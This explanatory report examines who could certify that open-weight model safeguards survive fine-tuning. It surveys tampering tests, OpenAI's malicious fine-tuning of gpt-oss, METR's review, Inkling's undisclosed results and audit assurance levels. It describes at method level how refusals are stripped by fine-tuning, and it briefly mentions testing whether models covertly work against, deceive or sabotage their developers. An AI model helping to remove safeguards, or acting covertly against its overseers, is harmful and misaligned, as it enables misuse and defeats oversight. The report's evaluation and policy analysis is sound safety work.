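# Who could certify that open-weight model safeguards survive fine-tuning

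## What a certificate would have to certify

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that store what it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Well-known examples are OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma and the models of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. Developers commonly train such models to withhold dangerous help, for instance with making a biological weapon, but anyone who has the weights can remove that protection by retraining the model. Somebody therefore has to judge before a release whether the safeguards will survive retraining by others, and it is not obvious who that should be.

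The judgement has to come before release because nobody can undo a release. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update of its closed model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because users download it more than three million times a month and OpenAI cannot withdraw their copies.

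A certifier is anyone who publicly states that a model meets a specified requirement and is accountable for that statement. Most of the difficulty is in specifying the requirement, since "the safeguards hold" is too vague to test.

### Safeguards that sit in the weights

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, which changes its weights. It is often harmless, as when a law firm fine-tunes a model on its own contracts so that it drafts in house style. An attacker can use the same procedure to train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. Tampering is the wider term for any modification meant to remove safeguards, including cutting out parts of the network or merging it with another model. Safeguards can also be lost by accident. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a joint paper in which Microsoft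 and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without reducing its performance. A company that adapted a model in good faith might therefore not notice that its protections had weakened.

Providers of closed models rely heavily on filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs. A developer can ship such filters with open weights, but the user can switch them off. Only safeguards trained into the weights therefore matter against an attacker.

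Trained refusal is one of the two main kinds of safeguard. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it generally declines such requests. The knowledge it declines to share stays in the weights, which helps explain why refusals are so easy to remove. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, warns that attackers can remove safeguards from open-weight models quickly and cheaply. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the American research institute RAND, calls the removal "pretty trivial and low-cost" in the interview *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (RAND, 2026). Her team had tested several models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (October 2026) counted more than 8,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face under the search word "abliterated",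 slang for a model stripped of its refusals. The number of search results doesn't show how many people use the models or for what.

The other main kind of safeguard is a lack of dangerous knowledge. A developer can filter documents about dangerous pathogens, for example, out of the training data, or apply "unlearning", extra training meant to erase the knowledge afterwards. Casper and colleagues report that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone the best safety-training and unlearning methods within dozens of steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights to a small batch of examples. By contrast, some models trained on filtered data have resisted thousands of steps in their developers' own tests, but Casper and colleagues credit no defence with resisting more than several hundred once outsiders attacked it.

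Filtering seems to work when the developer removes a whole field of science, but not for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as toxicity or refusal. OpenAI found that it did not work at all in gpt-oss.

### One test from start to finish

Testers cannot establish whether a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning by prompting alone. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) explains that prompts do not cover what an attacker can do with open weights, and that the worst behaviour a tester finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model can produce. In an adversarial fine-tuning test, the tester therefore retrains the model as an attacker would and measures the result.

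The tester first chooses what kind of attacker to test against, such as a hobbyist with one rented processor and a free weekend or a funded team with specialists. This choice determines the attack budget, which is the training steps, data, computing power, money and skill that the test allows. Next the tester picks the harm and a way to measure it, typically a set of exam-style questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge plus a set of harmful requests, and writes down in advance what score would count as a failure. Before any attack, the tester runs the model on both sets to get a baseline.

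The tester then fine-tunes the model many times with different data and training settings, because a safeguard that withstands one configuration can fail under another. *TamperBench* (2026), a framework for such tests, covers nine tampering threats and 21 models and searches through attack settings in this way. It scores general usefulness as well as safety, because an attack that removes refusals but leaves the model incoherent has not produced a dangerous model, and developers will not release a model that a defence has made useless.

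At the end the tester questions the retrained copies and has to boil the answers down to a score. A simple one multiplies two fractions:

score = accuracy on the hazardous-knowledge questions × share of harmful requests answered

In a hypothetical example, a model gets 70% of the questions right and answers 4% of the harmful requests, so it starts with a score of 0.70 × 0.04 = 0.028. After fine-tuning, it answers 96% of the requests and scores 0.70 × 0.96 = 0.672. The score rises only because the model refuses less often, not because it has learned anything new. A second model, trained on filtered data, gets 30% right on four-option questions, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. If it also answers 96% of the requests after fine-tuning, it scores 0.30 × 0.96 = 0.288, most of which is due to lucky guesses. The tester reports the highest score from all the runs, since a real attacker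 would keep the most successful copy.

A certificate has to include the fine-tuning budget in its main claim. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes the safeguards of any model, so a certificate that said only "survives fine-tuning" would be false for every model. A testable requirement would be that the model scores no higher than a given value on a given test after fine-tuning with any of the listed attack methods, up to a set number of steps and examples. The unit of the budget also matters, because a step count can make an attack sound harder than it is. Casper and colleagues note that an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

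### Durable, or harmless

A developer who calls a model safe to publish may mean that its safeguard survives fine-tuning (the durability claim) or that the model is not dangerous even with the safeguard removed (a capability claim). People often confuse the two, and a certificate that didn't specify which one it covered would be worthless. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (August 2026) explains that capability limits how much help a model could give an attacker, while guardrails determine how much of that help it actually gives.

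Suppose a developer publishes a small model that contains about as much biology as a school textbook, and one evening of fine-tuning removes all its refusals. The durability claim is false, but the capability claim is true, so the model poses little danger. Now suppose another developer publishes a large model with a specialist's knowledge of pathogens, and its refusals withstand every attack in the test. The durability claim holds for the budget tested, but because the capability claim is false, an attacker with a larger budget or a newer method than the tester's gets a specialist's help.

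OpenAI's gpt-oss is close to a real example of a model that is harmless even though its safeguards are not durable. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, deliberately fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and found that it still did worse than o3, a closed model below the "High" danger level on OpenAI's own scale. That result supports the claim about the model's capabilities but doesn't show whether its safeguards survive fine-tuning. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies on safety, says of the same model, "No tamper-resistant safeguards."

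With filtered training data, the claims are more similar because the safeguard is the missing capability, but they are still distinct. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment with a model that had learned nothing about biological threats but answered questions about them effectively when researchers put a textbook or a scientific paper in the prompt. A certifier could truthfully report that the model's ignorance survives fine-tuning, even though a user could still get the help by attaching a document. Anyone who certifies capability therefore has to test the model with the documents and search tools that an attacker would give it.

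The capability claim also has a weakness, because answering exam questions is very different from carrying out an attack. Guerra points out that information is only one small step towards an attack, which also requires getting materials, building and testing an agent, and releasing it, and that testing the risk from end to end is very hard. A certificate of harmlessness would therefore rest on proxies for harm. A certificate of durability would also need proxies, but the certifier could at least say exactly what was attacked, how, and for how long. It is disputed whether such a test reliably measures durability, and *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examines this question.

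### Reports, reviews, audits, attestations, certificates

Journalists and companies use these words almost interchangeably. They commit their issuers to very different things.

In a test report, a tester describes what they did and measured. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put its capabilities about eight months behind the frontier. This measurement does not amount to a statement that the model meets a requirement.

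In a methodology review, an outsider examines how the developer tested, without repeating the tests. METR (2025), a non-profit evaluator, did this for gpt-oss. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. A reviewer can catch a badly designed test but has to take the developer's measurements on trust.

An auditor checks records and procedures against written criteria. For an open-weight release, the criteria might include whether the company ran the tests it had promised, ran them on the weights it later published, and reported all the results, including unfavorable ones. When the criteria cover only procedure, a company can pass the audit even if fine-tuning easily removes its model's safeguards.

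An attestation is a statement, based on a review of the evidence, that a requirement has been met. An attestation issued by the developer is a self-attestation. Strictly speaking, a certificate is an attestation issued by an independent body.

A certificate also has to identify exactly which model file it covers, because anyone can copy and alter open weights. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check a file's cryptographic signature before testing its behaviour, to confirm that it is the file the developer published. A certificate for one set of weights would not cover a compressed version that someone else uploads later.

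Whether an assessor counts as "independent" depends on the definition. Conformity assessment, the standards world's term for showing that a product, process or body meets specified requirements, classifies assessors by their interest in the thing assessed. A first party makes or supplies it, which here means the developer. A second party has a user's interest in it, such as a bank that wants to run the model on its own servers. A third party is neither a supplier nor someone with a user's interest. AI researchers use the terms more loosely. Casper and colleagues use "second-party" testing to mean attacks by people other than a defence's inventors, but a standards body would call most of these attackers third parties. Because the labels describe only interests, and a third party may be incompetent, the standards world adds accreditation, a formal recognition of competence.

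### What any certifier needs

The value of a certifier's word depends on four things, including access and independence. The certifier needs the weights long enough before public release to fine-tune them, and to check a claim about filtered data, it probably also needs to see some of what the developer filtered. In practice, independence depends on whether the certifier could publish a failing result and still be in business a year later.

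The tester's technical skill matters more here than in most product testing, because an unskilled attack makes even a weak safeguard look strong. A laboratory that tests a steel bar badly may overestimate or underestimate its strength, but errors from attacking a model badly favour the developer.

Testing also costs money, for computing time and for people with scarce skills. Casper and colleagues describe an exhaustive test of tampering attacks as computationally prohibitive, so every certifier has to limit its testing. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) proposes as a rule that an evaluation should yield meaningful information about risk without imposing an excessive burden.

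Few organizations have the access and resources to test the safeguards as well as independence from the result. The developer has the weights, the engineers and the budget, but also an obvious stake in the answer. A university group may have no stake but get the weights only when they are released to everyone.

### Practice from 2025 to April 2026

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (RAND, May 2026), is the best available baseline. They argue that existing evaluation practices, largely designed for closed models, miss the risk factors that come with open weights. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches, PE1 to PE4, and check current practice against them for 37 families of open-weight models released from January 2025 through April 2026. One family fulfils all four approaches, while most fulfil none.

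The review covers how developers evaluate their models, not how dangerous the models are. A weak model from a careless developer would score badly and do no harm. Still, a certifier who hoped to rely on evidence that developers already produce would find none of the four kinds of evaluation in place for most model families.

Other evidence supports this. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed "No tamper-resistant safeguards" for all seven companies in its comparison that had published weights: OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. The institute worked largely from public model pages, so it could have missed a defence that a company had not publicised. If the entries are right, none of those releases had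 a durable safeguard to certify, and a certifier could have certified only the capability claim. Guerra finds it unclear whether developers will ever achieve tamper-resistant safeguards.

As of October 2026, no body is known to certify that an open-weight model's safeguards survive fine-tuning, and related measures fall short of this. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, which puts the duty on the developer. The US government runs a voluntary safety review, but according to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, it apparently excludes open-weight models, and little about the programme is public. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) proposes that American laboratories publish capable models on a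 regular schedule "once those models pass independent risk evaluations", but those evaluations would first need a standard for models to meet. According to Casper and colleagues, no standard procedure for tampering tests exists yet, and *TamperBench* describes a field in which each group chooses its own attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measure of success.

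## The developer certifies its own model

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to certify its own model, and there is a good case for it. The developer has the weights before anyone else and knows what it filtered out of the training data. It employs the people who trained the model and owns the software they used, so it can probably mount a stronger fine-tuning attack than an outsider could. It can also keep the attacked copies in-house, whereas every outside laboratory that held a model retrained for biological weapons would be another place it could leak from. If the safeguards fail, the developer can postpone the release and retrain the model.

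OpenAI used most of these advantages when it attacked its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before publishing it on 5 August 2025. This is the best-documented case of a developer doing so before release.

### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

Earlier developers had mostly reported how often the released model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that a determined attacker would use a modified copy. They therefore took gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, and tried to make it as dangerous as an attacker could. They call this malicious fine-tuning.

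Wallace and colleagues imagine an attacker who is technically skilled, can collect specialist data and has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful answers. The attacker can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is generous, since the original training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and would cost $4.2 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. However, Wallace and colleagues give the seven-figure sum only as an example and do not state how much computing their own attack used, so anyone who wanted to write the budget into a certificate would have to ask OpenAI for the amount.

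The study first tested the model's refusals. Extra training brought the refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to 0%, while the model kept its scores on general science questions. The refusals did not survive fine-tuning, so the durability claim was false for this attacker. The rest of the study tested the capability claim.

For biology, the team trained the model to search the web and gave it public and in-house specialist data. They added exercises in finding errors in laboratory protocols, because the model lagged furthest behind human experts on that task. They then compared it with experts and with o3 on four main tests.

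| Biology test | Expert score | gpt-oss after fine-tuning | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | about 20% | above the experts | lower |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | between the two | one point higher |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% (median) | below the experts | lower |
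| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | below the experts | lower |

The released model had scored 0% on the long written answers only because it refused to give them. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing. The one-point lead over o3 is also fragile. The paper used a near-final version of gpt-oss, and in OpenAI's model card, which covers the released version, o3 leads on that test too.

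SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open-weight rival when SecureBio began. Two newer Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out during the work, and OpenAI added them to its own comparisons. On most biology tests, OpenAI found an open model that scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before malicious fine-tuning. The exception was TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss was clearly ahead.

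OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models the way it fine-tuned gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. This error overstates the danger gpt-oss added, which strengthens the finding that it added little.

Training had less effect on the model's hacking ability. The team trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or system to find hidden text. It still scored three points below o3 on professional-level challenges, and its gain over the original model was within the margin of error. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks unaided. Other methods of improving the model's performance added at most four points, and Wallace and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They blame the weak results on general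 faults, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which the extra hacking training did little to fix.

They also list ways a real attacker might do better. They used limited training data and simple tools, and they did not try putting back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

### A verdict without a published threshold

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the tests. According to OpenAI, the group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the "High" level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning with the company's own training tools. In biology, High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

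The comparison with o3 was central to this conclusion because OpenAI had already placed o3 below High. But o3 was not far below. METR points out in its review that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. Whether a model about as good as o3 counted as High could therefore depend heavily on ProtocolQA and the score OpenAI required on it.

METR asked for clear criteria and the reasons behind them. OpenAI replied that it decided through "a holistic process" that included test results, threat models and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning they were recorded in advance. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Readers of the published work can see that the fine-tuned gpt-oss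 scored below o3 on most tests, but they have to rely on OpenAI's statement that the model was below High.

### What METR could review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to comment on its method. METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on a fine-tuned o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. The draft's preliminary results were also for o4-mini. The reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers for what OpenAI describes as a one-hour question session.

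OpenAI ran its experiments on gpt-oss after considering the reviewers' comments, so METR could find mistakes and improve the method beforehand. METR later checked the published paper against its recommendations but, as in any methodology review, accepted the measurements without verifying them.

OpenAI also limited what METR could recommend. A recommendation had to relate to catastrophic risk, propose either additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities, and be feasible to carry out within 14 business days using obtainable data. That time limit would exclude a long study of whether novices do better at laboratory work with the model's help, though such a study would match OpenAI's definition of High more closely than any exam.

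METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. The threat model also excluded attackers who start from a version of the model that someone else has improved. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights.

Within these limits, METR made its 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. METR read OpenAI's model card as saying that OpenAI had adopted nine of the 17, but METR's own table lists only eight as adopted, and METR considers one more partly addressed. OpenAI's totals in the card differ because they cover all the reviewers. OpenAI reports acting on 11 of 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 urgent ones. By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of seven recommendations for drawing out capabilities but only two of six for additional tests.

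The review improved the work. After METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, OpenAI corrected an earlier version that had overestimated performance and reran all the models. It also added exercises in finding protocol errors to the training data because METR had asked for material closer to ProtocolQA. The ProtocolQA correction should have lowered scores on that test, which mattered most for the threshold. The correction may well have been right, but as long as the threshold is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it affected the verdict.

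METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, which bears on its independence. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions and made one material edit. In discussing OpenAI's response on the threshold criteria, it had mentioned differences between the draft and the published paper, and OpenAI asked it to remove the mention because the company treats drafts as confidential. Readers therefore know that the versions differed in a way METR thought relevant to the thresholds, but not how.

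### Inkling and the missing results

Casper and colleagues, writing about 2025, named gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model they knew of with reported adversarial fine-tuning tests. Thinking Machines, the company led by Mira Murati, reports such tests for two models it published in July 2026, Inkling on 15 July and the smaller Inkling-Small on 30 July. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) had reported that the smaller model's weights would follow after testing.

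Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, outside tests and a fine-tuning study meant to draw out the models' worst-case capabilities. The internal tests covered dangerous knowledge, general misuse and harmful prompts in 17 languages, including prompts with images and sound. Four outside organizations had early access to Inkling. FAR.AI tested for help with hacking and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Scale AI looked for general misuse. Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might deceive or sabotage its operators.

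This outside testing was broader than METR's review of gpt-oss, and the testers worked with the model itself. The fine-tuning study is much harder to assess. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions "refusal-suppressed variants", versions modified to refuse less, which the company used to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. It concludes that Inkling poses no material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company gives no scores for these variants, no danger threshold and no attack budget, either in the card or in its longer account. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) repeats the statement for the smaller model, also without numbers. No technical report with the missing results had been found by October 2026.

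The company publishes a score of 98.6% for Inkling on StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model withstands known tricks for getting around its refusals. That score is for the model before anyone has tampered with it. For the model after tampering, which is the case that matters here, the company publishes only its conclusion.

Casper and colleagues' claim is therefore out of date if Inkling counts as a frontier model. That is doubtful, because Thinking Machines says neither model is among the most capable. If the claim covers only developers who published results for their fine-tuned versions, gpt-oss is still the only known case. RAND's count ended in April 2026, and it is unclear whether other developers have reported such tests since.

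Thinking Machines also asked an easier question than OpenAI did. OpenAI compared gpt-oss both with its own danger level and with existing open models. Thinking Machines mainly asked whether Inkling would add to the risk from models already available, although it also considered whether features such as image input made harmful capabilities easier to use. A comparison with existing models can justify a long series of small increases in risk. Suppose five developers each publish a model that scores two points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge. If the margin of error is three points, each can truthfully report no clear increase, yet the fifth model is ten points above the starting point. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

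### What a stricter developer would do

Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, has helped to write a more demanding set of rules with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) consider adversarial fine-tuning tests necessary before an open-weight release. They also want developers to examine other kinds of tampering and to test again whenever the training data, the training method or the model's tools change materially.

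The framework sorts releases into three zones. In the green zone, a developer may publish the weights only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously fine-tuned copies. In the yellow zone, it should restrict access or release the model in stages, and in the red zone, it should suspend the release. By this standard, weak refusals alone would not rule out a release.

Tse and colleagues also explain why testing a safeguard against a weak attacker is not enough. They distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced groups comparable to the model's developer. An ordinary user does not have to defeat a safeguard if a professional team has already done so and uploaded the result. A safeguard certified only against ordinary users would therefore not stop them for long.

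They recommend that auditors of open-weight models have full access to the weights and internal states, which METR did not have for gpt-oss. But they call for a third-party audit specifically when a release exceeds the best closed models. Few open-weight releases would meet that condition, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not, by CAISI's measurement. They ask for standardized tests and shared safety guidance for models level with the frontier, and consider simplified tests and self-governance sufficient for models well below it.

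The thresholds are a matter of judgement here too. Tse and colleagues want lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer cannot monitor or withdraw them, but they recommend a "holistic judgment" rather than a separate test for each factor. They accept that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. Their example of good practice is Z.ai's release of its own model, GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested it first, wider access followed, and Z.ai published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. In describing this release, they do not say whether those evaluations included fine-tuning.

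### How much the developer's word is worth

The developer has a conflict of interest because it wants to release the model. It also chooses the attacks, the score that counts as dangerous and the results it publishes, so it can reach a favorable verdict without saying anything false. With gpt-oss, OpenAI made all these choices and also decided what its reviewers could recommend.

Supporters of self-certification can reply that published methods and outside review expose weak tests. If a developer describes the fine-tuning attack it used, specialists can point out what it missed, and after the release anyone with enough money can try a stronger one. If that attack succeeded, it would publicly contradict a company that had called its model harmless, but by then others would have the weights.

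METR's review supports this reply on the design of the tests. The reviewers found real problems, and OpenAI fixed several of them before the release, which is more than a reader of the finished paper could have achieved. The review supports the reply much less on the threshold, because OpenAI released the model without filling the gap METR had identified, and METR could not require it to. The example didn't bind other developers either. A year later, Thinking Machines cited OpenAI's study but published less about its own study.

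A developer's claims also deserve more trust when they don't serve its commercial interests. OpenAI had no commercial reason to exaggerate how easily fine-tuning removed its model's refusals, so its report of a refusal rate near 0% is convincing. Its claim that the model is harmless without those refusals deserves less trust, because it favors release and depends on the undisclosed threshold.

METR proposes a remedy that would leave the testing with the developer. Ideally, a company would publish its danger thresholds and keep them the same from model to model. If new tests required changes, it could share the updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running any evaluation. The company would still choose the attacks and report the scores, but it could not decide what counted as a pass after seeing the scores.

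## A contracted outside evaluator certifies it

A developer that certifies its own model chooses the attacks, runs them and decides what counts as a pass. It could instead hire an outside evaluator to do all three. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a detailed case for having private companies and non-profits verify AI developers' safety claims using confidential information, much as accountants verify company accounts.

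The best reason to hire an outside evaluator is skill. A developer's staff mostly attack their own models, whereas a specialist firm attacks many companies' models and can reuse attacks that worked before. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors with several clients to notice patterns that no single company sees. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons takes both biologists and fine-tuning experts, and a lead evaluator can subcontract work it cannot do itself.

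An evaluator's staff also do not report to the people who set the launch date, although the company usually pays their fee. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on companies' own safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early so that a model ships on time.

A private evaluator can probably start sooner than a government body because it needs only a contract. If demand grows, firms can hire and new ones can open. Capacity matters because there are many models to test. RAND's review covered 37 open-weight families from just 16 months. Brundage and colleagues also don't want to rely entirely on governments for expertise and speed. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments, so their paper partly argues for work their own employers do.

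### What evaluators deliver now

In 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested early versions and launch candidates of its closed model o3. Pattern Labs, a security company that tests models' hacking abilities, is now called Irregular. FAR.AI does similar work on misuse and was among the outside testers of Inkling.

OpenAI sorts outside assessments into independent evaluations, reviews of its own methods, and probing by subject experts. In each case the outsider delivers findings and the company decides whether to release the model. OpenAI reports the findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant". An evaluator might find that a retrained model answers 96% of harmful requests, but would not normally say whether the developer should still publish the weights.

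The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body founded by AI developers, distinguishes confirmatory assessments from robustness assessments. In a confirmatory assessment, the outside evaluator checks how the developer ran its tests and whether the results support its conclusions. In a robustness assessment, the evaluator applies its own methods. The distinction matters a lot for fine-tuning, because an evaluator who repeats a developer's weak attack will get the same reassuring score, even though a different attack might break the safeguard.

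OpenAI gave outsiders more access in November 2026, announcing in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire had agreed to examine its internal models and safeguards. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether its models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. None of these assignments includes fine-tuning attacks on an open-weight model.

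Critics find the access too narrow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI in many cases also approves each member of the research teams. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, which it expects to deepen.

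### Four levels of assurance

Accountants can give limited or reasonable assurance about a statement. Limited assurance involves fewer checks, after which they report that they found nothing to suggest the statement is wrong. Reasonable assurance requires enough evidence to say that the statement is right in all important respects. An audit of annual accounts gives reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute.

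Brundage and colleagues adapt this idea into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels differ partly in how much access an auditor has to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can send prompts and read the answers. White-box access lets the auditor examine everything inside the model, including the weights, and grey-box access is somewhere in between.

| Level | Time | Main evidence | What the auditor could still miss |
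|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; some internal documents; company statements | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Grey-box access; removal of all safeguards; parts of the training data and logs; decision records; staff interviews | Problems in whatever the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
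| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Checks on the hardware itself; unannounced inspections; several independent audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The wording of an auditor's conclusion depends on the assurance level. In the paper's AAL-1 example, the auditor spent three weeks with black-box access and found no evidence that the system could reliably assist novel cyberattacks. In the AAL-2 example, the auditor reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that the company had followed its release rule.

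Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable, expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026, and judged the two highest levels not yet feasible. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more.

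### The level that a fine-tuning claim needs

Brundage and colleagues designed these levels for closed models and say that only part of their framework applies to open weights. They do not assign a level to the claim that safeguards survive fine-tuning, but the evidence available at each level suggests one.

An AAL-1 auditor could not run the test, because fine-tuning a model requires more than sending it prompts. The developer could offer a service that trains the model on its own computers with the auditor's data. But the developer would then see the attack and control its settings, and the auditor could not try other kinds of tampering.

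At AAL-2, the auditor can repeat some of the developer's fine-tuning runs and detect whether the developer reported only the favorable ones. The auditor also sees records of the developer's decisions. For gpt-oss, these might have shown which danger thresholds OpenAI had recorded in advance and whether it kept to them, a question METR had to leave open. An AAL-2 auditor could therefore certify that a developer had tested its model as described and followed its own release rule.

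An auditor needs the weights, or equal freedom to modify the model, to certify that the safeguards withstand attacks the developer did not anticipate. Brundage and colleagues say that greater assurance will probably require deeper access, including the ability to fine-tune, and they provide for full white-box access only at AAL-3. The rest of AAL-3 adds less here, because years of monitoring can show whether a company has quietly changed a closed product, but published weights do not change. Certifying a claim about fine-tuning therefore requires the company records of AAL-2 and the model access of AAL-3, for one model and for months rather than years.

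This combination should be easier to obtain for an open-weight model than for a closed one. Companies guard closed weights because a thief could copy the product, whereas an open-weight developer plans to publish them anyway. An early leak would still matter, particularly if the test later led the developer to cancel the release. Training data is harder to get, since developers often keep it secret even when they publish the weights. To certify that the developer had removed all documents on a dangerous topic, an auditor would need more than the subsets of the data available at AAL-2.

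Even with this access, a favorable result would resemble limited assurance. If 200 fine-tuning runs fail to break a safeguard, the evaluator can say only that it found no successful attack within the budget, because another run might have succeeded. It can be more certain when refusing a certificate, since a single run that breaks the safeguard lets it report with high confidence that the safeguard failed.

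### OpenAI's terms for assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI set out what it wants from outside assessors in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports the document's two central definitions. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, together with the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company adequately manages the risks of an activity, and it must state the remaining uncertainty and risk.

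These definitions suit open-weight models. A developer could claim that its model scores no higher than 0.30 on a given test after fine-tuning with any of six listed methods, for up to 5,000 steps on up to 10,000 examples. It would state the assumption that the attacker does not attach scientific papers to the prompt, and the limitation that it tested no other methods. In the safety case, it would have to explain why a score of 0.30 is low enough for release and what happens if an attacker takes 50,000 steps.

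The document names four areas for assessment, which Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists in full:

- safety cases for training, internal use and public release
- critical safeguards, both inside the company and after release
- dangerous capabilities in chemistry, biology, hacking and self-improvement
- serious incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions

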